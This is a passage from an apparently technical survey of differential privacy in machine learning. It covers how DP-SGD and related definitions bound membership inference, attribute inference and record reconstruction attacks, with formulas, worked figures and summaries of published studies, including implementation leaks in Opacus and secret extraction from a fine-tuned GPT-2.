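Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The derivation again assumes an attacker who sees every step. At each step, the target's contribution is present with probability q and absent otherwise, which gives a mixture of two bell curves. Cherubin and colleagues replace this mixture with a single bell curve centred at q times the gradient. If the target and the substitute have opposite gradients at the cap, the two centres are 2q apart at each step and 2q√T apart over the whole run. The known formula for the distance between two bell curves then gives the first term.

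For the run that Abadi and colleagues analyzed, with 10,000 steps, q = 0.01 and σ = 4, the formula gives an advantage of about 0.20. Their ε of 1.26 for adding or removing a record becomes 2.52 for replacing one, which limits the advantage to 0.85.

Developers can also use the formula to choose q and σ for a target advantage. To keep advantage below 0.02 over 5,000 steps, which means a success rate of at most 51%, q has to be at most about 0.00035 times σ. With 100,000 records and σ = 2, that allows batches of up to about 70 records.

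Cherubin and colleagues give the error term's order of magnitude but not its constant, so the first term alone is an approximation and not a proven limit. They compared this approximation at q = 0.001 with a numerical accountant that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss. For σ of at least 1, the two differed by no more than 0.01 up to 50 passes through the data and by about 0.02 at 100 passes. Below σ = 1 the gap became large, and they advise against using the formula there.

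The accountant can give a rigorous bound, which the formula does not, because the accountant's value of δ at ε = 0 is an upper bound on advantage. The formula is orders of magnitude faster, so a developer can try out settings interactively, but it saves little time once training is under way.

For a model trained on US census records with ε of about 0.5, Cherubin and colleagues directly calculated a ceiling of about 0.1 on the attacker's advantage. An attacker could guess membership correctly up to 55% of the time, or identify up to 20% of members while mislabeling 10% of non-members as members. Cherubin and colleagues consider this risk relatively high for an ε that most people would call extremely safe. The same approach yields a separate bound for attribute inference.

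### A few confident identifications

The attacker in the one-standard-deviation example does not have to aim for the best advantage. A higher threshold produces fewer accusations, and a larger share of them are right. If z is the threshold that a non-member's number exceeds with the chosen false positive rate, measured in standard deviations, then the true positive rate is Φ(μ − z). With μ = 1 this gives:

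| False positive rate | True positive rate | Advantage | Precision, half are members | Precision, one in ten is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | 69.1% | 0.383 | 69% | 20% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 0.289 | 80% | 30% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.082 | 90% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.017 | 95% | 67% |

In the last row, over 1,000 rounds with a member as the target and 1,000 with a non-member, the attacker accuses about 19 people, about 18 of them correctly. The advantage at that threshold is only 0.017. An attacker can therefore identify a few people with confidence even when the upper bound on advantage is low. The random noise determines which members the attacker catches, and each member runs the same 1.8% risk.

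The ceiling on advantage is also a poor guide to how many people an attacker could confidently identify as members, with few false positives. An advantage limit of 0.383 alone would allow a true positive rate of 38.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 20 times the real maximum. For a DP-SGD run with σ = 2, Cherubin and colleagues compared the limits on the true positive rate from advantage with those from the full trade-off curve. The limits were close at a false positive rate of 10% (12.8% from advantage and 11.3% from the curve), but at 1% they were 3.8% and 1.2%. A tight limit at low false positive rates therefore requires the full curve, which takes much longer to compute.

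### When the code does something else

All these calculations concern the noisy sum of the gradients. The algorithm of Abadi and colleagues then divides that sum by the average batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this division, which analysts have usually ignored as harmless, can leak membership.

Dividing by the average batch size leaks information, unlike dividing by a fixed number. The average is q times the number of records, so adding one person changes the divisor and therefore the amount of noise in the published update. The change is too small to notice in any single weight, but every weight has the same amount of noise, so an attacker can pool the weights to estimate it. The leak therefore grows with model size, while the usual guarantee does not depend on model size. When every record takes part in every step, Wang and colleagues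 prove that the true leakage exceeds the usual guarantee once the model is large enough. For random batches, they prove only that their own guarantee is weaker than the usual one, because their proof gives the attacker extra information about who was in each batch.

Wang and colleagues then audited four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD. They ran a single training step 10,000 times on data sets of four and five images and tried to tell which data set had produced the update. All four implementations leaked more than the claimed guarantee allows. For the three Opacus-based methods, they used a library version that matched each paper's description, because the published code relied on versions with a different divisor.

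Real training sets contain far more than four images. Going from four records to five changes the noise by a fifth, and an attacker can use 20,000 weights to measure its size to within about half a percent. With 60,000 records the change is one part in 60,000, but even with 1.5 million weights the attacker can measure the noise only to about one part in 1,700 at each step. An attacker who could subtract everyone's gradients exactly would need about 1,200 such steps to gather as much evidence as in the one-standard-deviation example. Wang and colleagues did not audit large data sets or runs of more than one step, because their method is too slow.

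Recent versions of Opacus, up to 1.5.4, by default divide by the average batch size rounded down. Adding a person usually leaves this divisor unchanged, and then the usual guarantee holds. At q = 0.005 the divisor changes for only one data-set size in 200, but the effect is then much larger. For example, going from 140,199 records to 140,200 raises the divisor from 700 to 701, a change of one part in 700.

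Dividing by the average batch size reveals how many records the data set contains. An attacker who already knows every other record can use that number to determine whether the target's record is included. Other attackers learn only a total that many organisations publish anyway, and Lebeda and colleagues treat the average batch size as public in their proofs. The number of records is fixed in the replacement game, so the division does not affect the limit that Cherubin and colleagues derive. The limit of Mahloujifar and colleagues requires a divisor chosen without reference to the data, or no division, which Opacus 1.5.4 offers as an option.

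Ordinary programming mistakes also create gaps between proof and code. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software on pairs of data sets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers for both, and looked for differences where the code should not depend on the data. They found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, including mistakes in how much one record could change a result.

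The way a program picks its batches can matter even more. The usual accounting assumes that each record enters a batch independently, but many programs use batches of a fixed size, or shuffle the data and split it into batches. In a fixed-size batch, a record that enters pushes another one out, which can double its effect on the sum. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Lebeda and colleagues calculated ε = 0.96 with independent sampling and ε = 15.26 with fixed-size batches. Getting back to ε = 0.96 with fixed-size batches takes twice as much noise.

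## Limits on inferring attributes and reconstructing records

The membership game has only two equally likely answers, whereas a hidden field can have dozens of possible values, some far more common than others, and a whole record can have vastly more. A limit on how well an attacker can guess them has to start from how often the attacker would have been right anyway, and researchers disagree about how to measure that.

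### Two baselines for a guessed field

Yeom and colleagues compare an attacker's success on training records with the same attacker's success on other records. They don't compare it with the best guess possible without the model, because a more accurate model would then appear to leak more even if it helped the attacker just as much with people outside the training data.

Yeom and colleagues' score is the attacker's success rate on members of the training set minus its success rate on non-members. An attacker can therefore raise the score by deliberately guessing wrong about people who don't seem to be in the training set. Yeom and colleagues accept this because an attacker who can do it has already worked out something about who is a member. The score can also be close to zero when the attacker is almost always right. In their analysis of linear models, this happens when a field affects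 the prediction so strongly that it is easy to recover for members and non-members alike.

Differential privacy limits this kind of advantage because any attribute attack can be turned into a membership attack with the same advantage. The attacker hides the field, runs the attribute attack, and answers "member" if that attack fills the field in correctly. The tightest membership limit from ε and δ, 0.46 at ε = 1, therefore applies to attributes too. No such limit applies to how much better an attacker does than someone guessing without the model when the attacker initially knows little about the population.

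### An attack that differential privacy did not weaken

Jayaraman and Evans measured that second gain. They trained small neural networks on 50,000 Texas hospital records and on 50,000 records from the 2019 US census. The hospital model predicted which surgical procedure a patient had, and the census model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. The attacker had complete records for some other people and wanted to pick out Hispanic patients or Asian census respondents from 10,000 people in the training data.

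Attacks that only query the model rarely beat imputation. One published method guessed race correctly for 6% of census records, while always guessing the most common race would have been correct for 78%. Jayaraman and Evans therefore designed an attack that uses the network's internal activations. It runs the attacker's own records through the model, finds the ten neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the sensitive value, and ranks the targets by those neurons' activity. The attacker can combine this ranking with imputation.

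The combined attack helped attackers who had few sample records. With 500 sample records from the census, imputation correctly identified 25 of the 100 people it ranked most likely to be Asian, and the combined attack correctly identified 85 of its top 100. With 5,000 sample records, imputation alone reached 91 and the combined attack added nothing.

They then retrained both models with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The hospital model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%, while the census model stayed at 86%. The attack on the hospital model worked about as well as before. On the census model it worked slightly better, perhaps because the average correlation between the ten neurons and the sensitive value had risen from 0.29 to 0.38.

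The table applies both baselines to the private hospital model, using the attack on the neurons alone.

| Comparison | Attack | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members against non-members, with 5,000 sample records | 49% | 48% | 1 point |
| Model against no model, with 50 sample records | 46% | 24% | 22 points |

An attribute attacker gains almost nothing from a model trained with differential privacy under the first comparison, but under the second the attacker nearly doubles the share of correct guesses, and the added noise makes no difference.

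Another experiment helps explain the disagreement. In the hospital model trained without differential privacy, Jayaraman and Evans found that the attack identified an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation would have labelled non-Hispanic. When they deleted those patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of the patients were still exposed, and 11 others became exposed for the first time. The model had learned how ethnicity correlates with the other fields in these hospitals, and an attacker could apply those correlations to anyone.

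A patient in this group gains nothing by staying out of the data. Jayaraman and Evans suggest restricting access to the model or finding ways to limit what it reveals about the population. Differential privacy for individual records is not designed to do the latter.

### How far one field moves the gradient

If the attacker already knows the population, the model can reveal more about the target only through the target's own record. In DP-SGD, that record affects the model through its gradient. Changing one field usually changes the gradient less than replacing the whole record with another person's, so attribute inference should be harder than membership inference.

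No general proof can show this, however. Cherubin and colleagues point out that a model could have a gradient of length C in one direction when the hidden field is 0 and of length C in the opposite direction when it is 1. Guessing the field is then exactly as easy as guessing membership in the worst case. Any better limit needs facts about the gradients, and they collect those facts during training. At each step, the modified algorithm does the following:

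1. It takes each record in the batch and fills the sensitive field with every possible value in turn.
2. It computes the capped gradient for every version.
3. It notes R_t, the greatest distance between the gradients of two versions of the same record.

With the same approximation as in their membership formula, the limit is

advantage ≤ erf(q‖R‖ / (2√2 · σC)) + an error term of order √(qT) / σ

where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared R_t. The largest possible R_t is 2C, and putting that in at every step gives back the membership formula. If the field moves the gradient only a tenth as far, the first term shrinks to roughly a tenth, provided it was small to begin with.

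Cherubin and colleagues tested this on two data sets. Adult has records on 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the hidden field was age, with 73 possible values. Purchase has records on 197,324 customers, with 600 yes-or-no fields showing whether they bought particular items, and the hidden field was the first item. The success rates are calculated for two equally likely answers.

| Data set and goal | Limit on advantage | Limit on success rate | Limit on true positive rate at 10% false positives |
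|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 0.07 | 53% | 16% |
| Adult, membership | 0.12 | 56% | 20% |
| Purchase, one item | 0.01 | 51% | 11% |
| Purchase, membership | 0.13 | 57% | 23% |

For a hidden field, a true positive means correctly naming one especially damaging value, such as the purchase of a particular product.

The purchased item is almost perfectly safe, but it is one field out of 600. A field that matters more to the prediction could have a much higher limit. The developer also has to choose the field before training, because the calculation needs gradients from every step.

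Those extra gradients take a lot of computation, since each Adult record needs 73 of them and the algorithm must compare every pair. Another version measures how far each gradient lies from their average and doubles the greatest distance. It ran about ten times faster and changed the result by only about 0.005.

Publishing the limit could itself reveal that an unusual record was in the training data, because that one record may determine R_t. Cherubin and colleagues advise keeping the limit private wherever membership is sensitive. They consider it safe to publish if only the hidden field is sensitive, because the calculation covers every possible value of that field, regardless of which is true.

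### Fields with many possible values

A different route needs no measurements but assumes that all values of the field are equally likely. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who knows every other record and wants to fill in a field with m possible values. With δ = 0, they prove that the success rate on the target minus the success rate on a fresh record is at most the smaller of

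(e^ε − 1) / m and ((m − 1) / m) · (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The first expression comes from multiplying the chance of a lucky guess, 1/m, by e^ε and then subtracting 1/m. The second comes from replacing the true value with a random draw. With probability 1/m, the draw gives the same value and nothing changes. Otherwise, the attacker has to choose between two candidates, as in the membership game.

At ε = 1 the limit is 0.23 for a field with two possible values, 0.17 for one with ten and 0.017 for one with a hundred. For two values, the limit means a success rate of at most 73%, compared with 50% for guessing, exactly as in membership inference. The earlier figure of 0.46 is the same 0.23 gain divided by the largest possible gain, which is one half.

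The two baselines are equal when all m values are equally likely. Any guess then matches a fresh record with probability 1/m, and so does the best guess made without the model.

Yeom and colleagues showed how to convert attribute attacks into membership attacks, so any limit on membership advantage also limits attribute advantage. This in effect gave a limit for arbitrary attacks under differential privacy before Guerra-Balboa and colleagues presented theirs as the first. Only the dependence on m is new in their bound, and it makes a large difference for fields such as postcodes or surnames.

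### Reconstruction robustness

Limits on recovering a whole record also need a definition of "close enough". In Balle and colleagues' reconstruction game, an attack wins if its error is at most η. They call a training procedure (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack wins with probability above γ, whatever the other records are.

Their baseline, κ, is the best chance of winning with one fixed guess made without the model. It depends on η and on the prior, which is a probability distribution describing what the attacker believes about the missing record. With δ = 0, differential privacy guarantees

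γ ≤ κ · e^ε

To see why, suppose training had used an unrelated record from the same population instead of the target. The attacker's reconstruction would then be independent of the target and would succeed with probability at most κ. Replacing that record with the target multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε.

A looser definition of success raises κ and therefore the limit. Suppose a person's age is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. A guess is exactly right 1% of the time, and at ε = 1 the limit is 2.7%. If being within five years counts as success, a guess of 50 succeeds 11% of the time and the limit rises to 30%.

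For images, Balle and colleagues used error functions such as the squared pixel difference and a learned measure of how alike two pictures look. The learned measure is closer to what a person in the photograph would care about, but it makes κ harder to calculate. Here, κ is the chance that some single stock image would look sufficiently like a random picture from the population.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues raise two objections to this framework. One is that κ · e^ε can exceed 1. For κ = 1/2 and ε = 1 it is 1.36, which rules nothing out. They prove an alternative for exact reconstruction,

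γ ≤ κ · (1 + (m − 1) · (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))

where m is now the number of possible records. In the same example it gives 73%.

Their other objection is that reconstruction robustness limits the attacker's total success rate, including successes that don't depend on the target's participation. If an attacker learns from a medical model that 90% of smokers have cancer and infers that a certain smoker has it, the inference counts as a successful reconstruction.

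They therefore subtract the chance that the same reconstruction would match a fresh record from the population, which extends Yeom and colleagues' baseline from single fields to whole records. With δ = 0, the difference is at most the smaller of κ · (e^ε − 1) and (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1). The objection is weaker if the attacker's prior already includes the link between smoking and cancer, because κ is then itself about 90%, and comparing γ with κ shows that the model added little.

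### Why a large ε can still stop a hard guess

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, replace κ · e^ε with a formula that never exceeds 1. Let p be the prior success rate of the attacker's guess, meaning the chance that it would be right for a fresh draw from the prior. If δ = 0 and ε refers to replacing one record with another, then

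success rate ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

This extends Thudi and colleagues' limit on precision from the guess "this person is a member" to any guess. In both cases, seeing the finished model can multiply the odds that the guess is right by at most e^ε.

At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981. Even odds become at most 2,981 to 1, a success rate of 99.97%. A guess with one chance in a million starts at odds of 1 to 999,999, which become at most 2,981 to 999,999, a success rate of about 0.3%.

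| Success rate without the model | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 4 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10 | 23.2% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 5.2% | 74.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 0.30% |

An ε too large to prevent membership inference at even prior odds can still prevent an attacker from recovering a long random number. The upper bound on the attacker's chance of success reaches one half when e^ε equals the prior odds against a correct guess. For a one-in-a-million guess, this happens at ε = 13.8. If the guess is ten times less likely to be correct, ε can be about 2.3 higher before the bound reaches one half.

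For hard guesses, the older limit of κ · e^ε gives almost the same answer. The new formula improves on it for easy guesses and for populations in which some records are common and others rare. Suppose half the patients have no diagnosis and the other half are spread evenly among half a million rare conditions. The best guess without the model is "no diagnosis", so κ is one half. At ε = 1, κ · e^ε is then about 1.36, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The new formula uses the probability of the guess the attacker makes, so an attacker who names one of the rare conditions will be right at most 2.7 times in a million.

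This explanation does not cover every failed attack. Swanberg and colleagues note that the best reconstruction attacks have failed against DP-SGD with ε anywhere from 100 to a billion. At ε = 100, the formula guarantees protection only for records that are at least about as hard to guess as 144 random bits. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits, so even if every bit were random, the formula would guarantee little protection above ε ≈ 17,000. Something else must therefore cause attacks on records of that size to fail at ε = 1,000,000,000. The attacks may be weak, or ε may greatly overstate what the model leaks.

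### Conversions, failures and several targets

Many developers report ε for adding or removing a record, in which case the formula needs twice that value. Doubling ε from 8 to 16 raises the limit for the one-in-a-million guess from 0.3% to 90%. The 90% limit applies to what an attacker might conclude from one unusually revealing model. Averaged over training runs, the attacker succeeds at most 0.3% of the time, because adding the target to the training data multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most e⁸.

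When δ is positive, the limit holds only on average, not for each trained model separately, and it grows by up to nδ for an attack on n people. With one target and δ = 10⁻⁵, nδ is 0.001 percentage points. At ε = 8, this hardly matters for a one-in-a-million guess, but it is larger than the rest of the limit for a one-in-a-billion guess.

Swanberg and colleagues also allow the attacker to target many people at once. With δ = 0, the attacker is no more likely to exceed any given number of correct guesses than a set of independent biased coins, one for each target, is to exceed that number of heads. For 100 people and a field with ten equally likely values, each coin lands heads 23.2% of the time at ε = 1. The attacker therefore gets at most about 23 people right on average, compared with 10 for someone guessing without the model, and the chance of getting more than 30 right is under 5%.

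These calculations, like the simplest limits on membership, ignore the shape of the noise. Kulynych and colleagues use the whole trade-off curve in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025). They treat a correct guess as the "member" verdict in a test whose false positive rate is the prior success rate p. The highest true positive rate the curve allows at p is a limit on the attacker's success. The same formula covers inferring attributes, reconstructing whole records and re-identifying people in anonymised data.

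Suppose the noise leaves any two possible values of the target one standard deviation apart. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the value without the model, the trade-off curve limits their success rate with it to 0.009%. If the chance is one half, the limit is 84%, although the best attacker reaches only 69%. The limit is loose because it comes from comparing the real training run with one in which a random value replaces the true one, and half the time the random value is the true one. Swanberg and colleagues extended their own approach to trade-off curves and found that, for a single target, it gave a substantially tighter bound at every noise level they tried.

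### Secrets in a fine-tuned language model

Tests of memorisation in language models often plant a random number in the training text and check whether an attacker can extract it. Real secrets are seldom random. Swanberg and colleagues compared three kinds:

- Random nine-digit numbers, each with a probability of one in a billion.
- Nine-digit passwords. They assumed that popularity follows Zipf's law, under which a few choices account for a large share of all users.
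- Names in emails from the energy company Enron. They took 500 passages, collected the names, and used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how well each name fitted the surrounding text.

They then calculated the largest ε that keeps the attacker's advantage at or below 0.05 for the easiest secret of each kind, with δ = 10⁻⁵. Inverting their formula gives the prior success rates for the passwords and names.

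| Secret | Prior success rate for the easiest one | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 17.8 |
| Name in an email | about 0.5% | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password | about 18% | 0.25 |

At ε = 10, the formula allows an attacker an advantage of nearly 1 for the most common password and the most predictable name, but only a negligible advantage for random numbers. A test with random numbers would therefore make ε = 10 look very safe. Protection also varies within one kind of secret. At ε = 1, the limit on advantage is 0.24 for the most common password and far below 0.05 for a typical one.

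The password figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the most common password belonged to 1% of users instead of 18%, the same formula would allow an ε of about 1.8.

Swanberg and colleagues also attacked a real model, using much simpler secrets. They added 100 artificial records to the data used to fine-tune GPT-2 with DP-SGD. Each record paired a new identifying token (a unit of text that the model processes) with a secret token from a list of ten. They shrank the three prior distributions to fit these ten choices. The attacker saw only the finished model, gave it the identifying token, and combined its predictions with the prior.

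For comparison, they worked out the best possible attack on an idealised problem in which the attacker sees the secrets directly, with Gaussian noise added. This corresponds to seeing every training step when the gradients don't interfere with one another. When the ten choices were equally likely, the limit almost exactly matched this attack. For uneven priors, the limit was higher than the best attack could reach, so the proof could be improved there.

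The attack on the finished model came close to the ideal attack at ε = 1, where there was little to find, and at ε = 100. At ε = 10 it fell well short, especially for uneven priors. Swanberg and colleagues think this is partly because the network may memorise a secret early in training and later forget it, which an attack without access to the intermediate models could miss.

They found a similar gap when they released noisy tables of counts, such as the number of unemployed people of a given age and marital status, instead of a trained model. The attacker tried to fill in one field for 100 people. At ε = 1, guessing sex from the other fields was right 56% of the time, and the attack was right 65% of the time. The limit, which the attacker has at most a 5% chance of exceeding, was 84%. For most fields in the two data sets, the limit was 80% or higher, because these fields were already easy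 to guess and even a strong guarantee could not ensure a low success rate.

### Independent records and a known population

The formula applies only if the targets' hidden values are independent of one another given what the attacker knows. It still applies if the attacker knows, or even chose, the other records in the training data.

Independence fails, for example, when the data include relatives. Suppose ten members of a family are in the data and either all or none of them carry a gene variant that 1% of families have. At ε = 1, the formula would limit the attacker's success in naming them as carriers to 2.7%. But switching the family from "carrier" to "non-carrier" changes ten records, so the factor is e¹⁰ and the limit is 99.6%.

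Independence also fails when the attacker doesn't know the population. Each training record then gives the attacker information about people in general, and so about the target. This was true of the attackers with few sample records in Jayaraman and Evans' experiments. With 500 census records, imputation was right 25% of the time. Putting p = 25% and ε = 1 into the formula gives a limit of 48%, but the attack on the private model was right 86% of the time.

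The comparison is rough, because each method chose its own 100 people, but it shows the effect of taking p from a poorly informed guesser. In the formula, p should be the success rate of someone who already knows the population. With 5,000 sample records, imputation was right 91% of the time. That value of p gives a limit of about 96% at ε = 1, and the attack stays below it.

To use the formula, a developer therefore has to estimate what the best-informed attacker could guess without the model. Swanberg and colleagues leave open how the limits change for an attacker whose beliefs about the population are only approximately right.

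## Limits that hold only for attackers who know less

A large ε can still stop an attacker from guessing a long secret, partly because the attacker's chance of guessing it was low to begin with. Membership inference usually starts from even odds, where the bound at ε = 7 allows a success rate of 99.9%. Yet companies have deployed systems with ε of 7 or more, and Lowy and colleagues point out that the best known attacks do badly against models trained with ε of 8 and above. One possible reason is that the bound assumes a worst-case attacker who knows every other training record, and real attackers hardly ever do. Several groups have therefore proved limits for attackers who know less.

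### How much noise the worst-case attacker demands

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, calculated how much noise it takes to hold off the worst-case attacker. They consider one epoch, a single pass through the data in M steps, with each record used in exactly one step. The attacker sees the noisy gradient sum from every step and subtracts the other records' gradients. This leaves M numbers, which are pure noise if the target is absent. If the target is present, one of them is higher by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise, but the attacker doesn't know which.

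A simple attack is to look at the largest number and answer "member" if it exceeds 1/σ. The target's own number does so half the time. The largest of M pure-noise draws is on average no more than √(2 ln M), so if 1/σ is above that level, false alarms are rare. It follows that either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or the attacker's advantage is at least about ½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With 390 steps, a developer who sets σ below 0.29 gives an attacker an advantage of at least 0.44. More data hardly helps, because the threshold falls very slowly and is still 0.17 at 23 million steps. If each record enters batches at random, this minimum advantage shrinks by about a third, but the threshold stays the same.

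Noise at the threshold is still far too weak for a good privacy guarantee. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, σ = 0.29 gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 103.7 after ten. Test accuracy after ten epochs was 40.4%, compared with 80.1% without noise.

The theorem limits σ, but developers can partly make up for the accuracy lost to a large σ with larger batches and better tuning. Ertan and van Dijk tuned most of the training settings for noise-free training and then kept them fixed. With batches of 512, accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 59.8%. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, cite a private training method that reaches 72% on the same images at ε = 1.

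Ertan and van Dijk blame the assumptions about the attacker more than DP-SGD, and suggest weaker but still rigorous definitions of privacy as one option.

### An attacker who knows the pool but not the draw

Lowy and colleagues assume an attacker who has unlimited computing power and fully knows the training procedure, but doesn't know which other records were used for training. The attacker knows a pool X of 2n records, such as all the patients of a hospital, and knows that the developer drew n of them at random. Each person in the pool therefore has a 50% chance of being in the training set D.

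A procedure M satisfies (ε̃, δ)-practical membership privacy for X if, for every record x in the pool and every set O of outcomes,

Pr(M(D) ∈ O | x ∈ D) ≤ e^ε̃ · Pr(M(D) ∈ O | x ∉ D) + δ

and the same holds with the two cases exchanged. This looks like differential privacy, but each probability is now an average over all the training sets that contain x, or all those that don't. The condition also concerns one pool instead of every possible data set.

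With δ = 0, the attacker's success rate is at most

1 / (1 + e^−ε̃)

for each person in the pool and for every attack rule. The worst-case limit has the same form with ε in place of ε̃. An ε-differentially private procedure always has an ε̃ no greater than ε, because an average over neighbouring data sets cannot differ by more than the most extreme pair does.

The gap between the two can be unlimited, as in a small example from their proofs. The pool contains the numbers 0 to 5, the training set is three of them, and the procedure publishes the sum of those three modulo 6 (the remainder after dividing by 6) without noise. An attacker who knows two of the three numbers can work out the third, so no finite ε applies. If the attacker knows only the pool, their guess about whether a given number was in the training set is right at most two-thirds of the time. When the training set is six numbers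 out of twelve, a similar procedure keeps this weaker attacker's success rate below 52%.

#### From ε = 7.5 to 0.1

The exponential mechanism is a standard private method for choosing one option from a fixed list. It picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(−ε · loss / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one record can change the loss. In the paper's best-known result, Lowy and colleagues found that ε̃ is about ε/75 for certain pools. At ε = 7.5, the mechanism would let a worst-case attacker succeed 99.9% of the time, but for such a pool ε̃ is 0.1, and an attacker who knows only the pool succeeds at most 52.5% of the time.

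The evidence comes from simulations in which the mechanism chose a central point for six records drawn from a pool of twelve. Computing time grows exponentially with n, which ruled out larger examples. The table shows two of the simulated pools.

| Pool | ε over all data sets | ε over data sets from this pool | ε̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per record, no outliers added | 28.5 | 5 | 2.14 |
| Five numbers per record, two extreme outliers | about 10 | 10 | 0.12 |

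In the first pool, most of the improvement comes from these records being easier to protect than the worst imaginable ones, regardless of what the attacker knows. This lowers ε from 28.5 to 5. The attacker's ignorance lowers it further to 2.14, which still permits a success rate of 89%.

In the second pool, nearly all the improvement comes from the attacker not knowing whether the outliers are in the training set. An attacker who knows can allow for their large effect and detect the target's smaller one, which the outliers would otherwise hide. The drop from 7.5 to 0.1 is therefore a result about unusual pools and about choosing from a short list, and doesn't carry over to neural networks without further proof.

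#### The Gaussian mechanism

Lowy and colleagues also studied Gaussian noise added to the average of 100 records, each with 20 numbers. Even when ε for the worst-case attacker was 10 on data sets from the pool, ε̃ was below 0.9, which limits the success rate to about 71%.

Their proof swaps the target for each of the other 2n − 1 records in turn, calculates how well an attacker could tell the two results apart, and averages these values. In effect, this assumes the attacker knows the rest of the training set. The improvement comes from the fact that most swaps move the average much less than the worst swap would. An attacker who doesn't know the other records might do even worse.

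Lowy and colleagues analyzed a single release rather than a full DP-SGD run, so their figures suggest why attacks on DP-SGD often fail but do not limit how well those attacks can succeed.

### An attacker without the target's record

In *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who lacks a different piece of knowledge, the record whose membership is being tested. This attacker may choose the whole data set D and knows the training procedure. A curator then trains either on D or on D plus that record, and the attacker has to decide which. The motivating case is a hospital that shares a model with outsiders but never releases its data.

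The worst-case attacker compares two known bell curves, one for each possible data set, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best test for that comparison. The attacker here knows only the curve for D. The extra record might have pushed the result up or down, by any amount up to the cap. No single test is best in both cases, because the best test is to accuse when the result is unusually high if the record pushed it up, or unusually low if the record pushed it down.

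The attacker can compromise by measuring how far the result lies from the expected value in either direction. Half of the permitted false alarms then go to each side. For a single number and a shift of μ standard deviations, this gives

true positive rate = Φ(μ − z) + Φ(−μ − z)

where z is the threshold that pure noise exceeds with a probability of half the false positive rate. With μ = 1, the two attackers compare as follows.

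| False positive rate | True positive rate with the target's record | True positive rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.9% | 26.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The best advantage falls from 0.383 to about 0.21. It falls further when the release has many coordinates and the attacker doesn't know which ones the record would affect, because the attacker must then look for a small shift in every direction at once. Kaissis and colleagues still mostly use the one-coordinate figures, because an attacker who designs D may be able to confine the record's effect to one coordinate. When they planted such a record in a single training step, the attack's error rates matched their curve exactly.

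#### Spending the difference on accuracy

Kaissis and colleagues then used these limits to train with less noise. They reduced the noise until the attacker without the record had the same error rates as a worst-case attacker under the original guarantee. At ε of about 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67% to 81%. On a language task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) it rose from 78% to 80%, and on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, from 46% to 48% at ε = 10.

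The more accurate models give less protection against anyone who has the record. In the example with μ = 1, a developer could cut the noise by about a third before the uninformed attacker's advantage reached 0.383, but an attacker with the record would then have an advantage of 0.54.

This matters because a membership attacker usually does have the record. Someone asking whether a patient was in the data, for example, already has that patient's details to test. Kaissis and colleagues liken their attacker to one who runs a version of LiRA that trains imitation models only without the target record. But that attacker leaves out the other half of the imitation models, those trained with the target, to save computing time. Someone with the record and more computing power could train them too.

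### Averaging over outcomes or over people

*Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) limits only the attacker's overall success rate. If the developer trains on a random half of a pool, the attacker may correctly guess whether any given person was in that half at most ½ + η of the time. Differential privacy implies such a limit, but a procedure can also meet it directly.

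The noise then depends on how much the result varies from one random half of the pool to another, rather than on the most that one record could change it. Izzo and colleagues construct a case in which the noise needed for differential privacy grows exponentially with the number of records, while the noise their method needs stays constant. But to limit attackers to a 60% success rate (η = 0.1), their general method adds noise on a scale of about 3,800 times the result's natural standard deviation if the developer knows only the variance, and about 240 times with more detailed knowledge. The general method therefore helps only when the result barely changes from one half of the pool to another.

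In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci argue that even when an attacker's overall success is limited, the attacker may still identify a few members with certainty. They therefore limit the entire trade-off curve. They assume that the attacker cannot see or tamper with the training data, and that the target is drawn at random from the population.

Because the target is chosen at random, the limit also averages over people. Suppose the limit is the curve for a shift of one standard deviation, and one person in 10,000 belongs to some rare type. An attacker who accuses only people of that type could catch about 87% of the members among them, with a false positive rate of 1% within the group, without exceeding the limit for the whole population. If the same curve applied to each person separately, the attacker could catch only 9% at the same false positive rate.

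### PAC privacy and a million predictions

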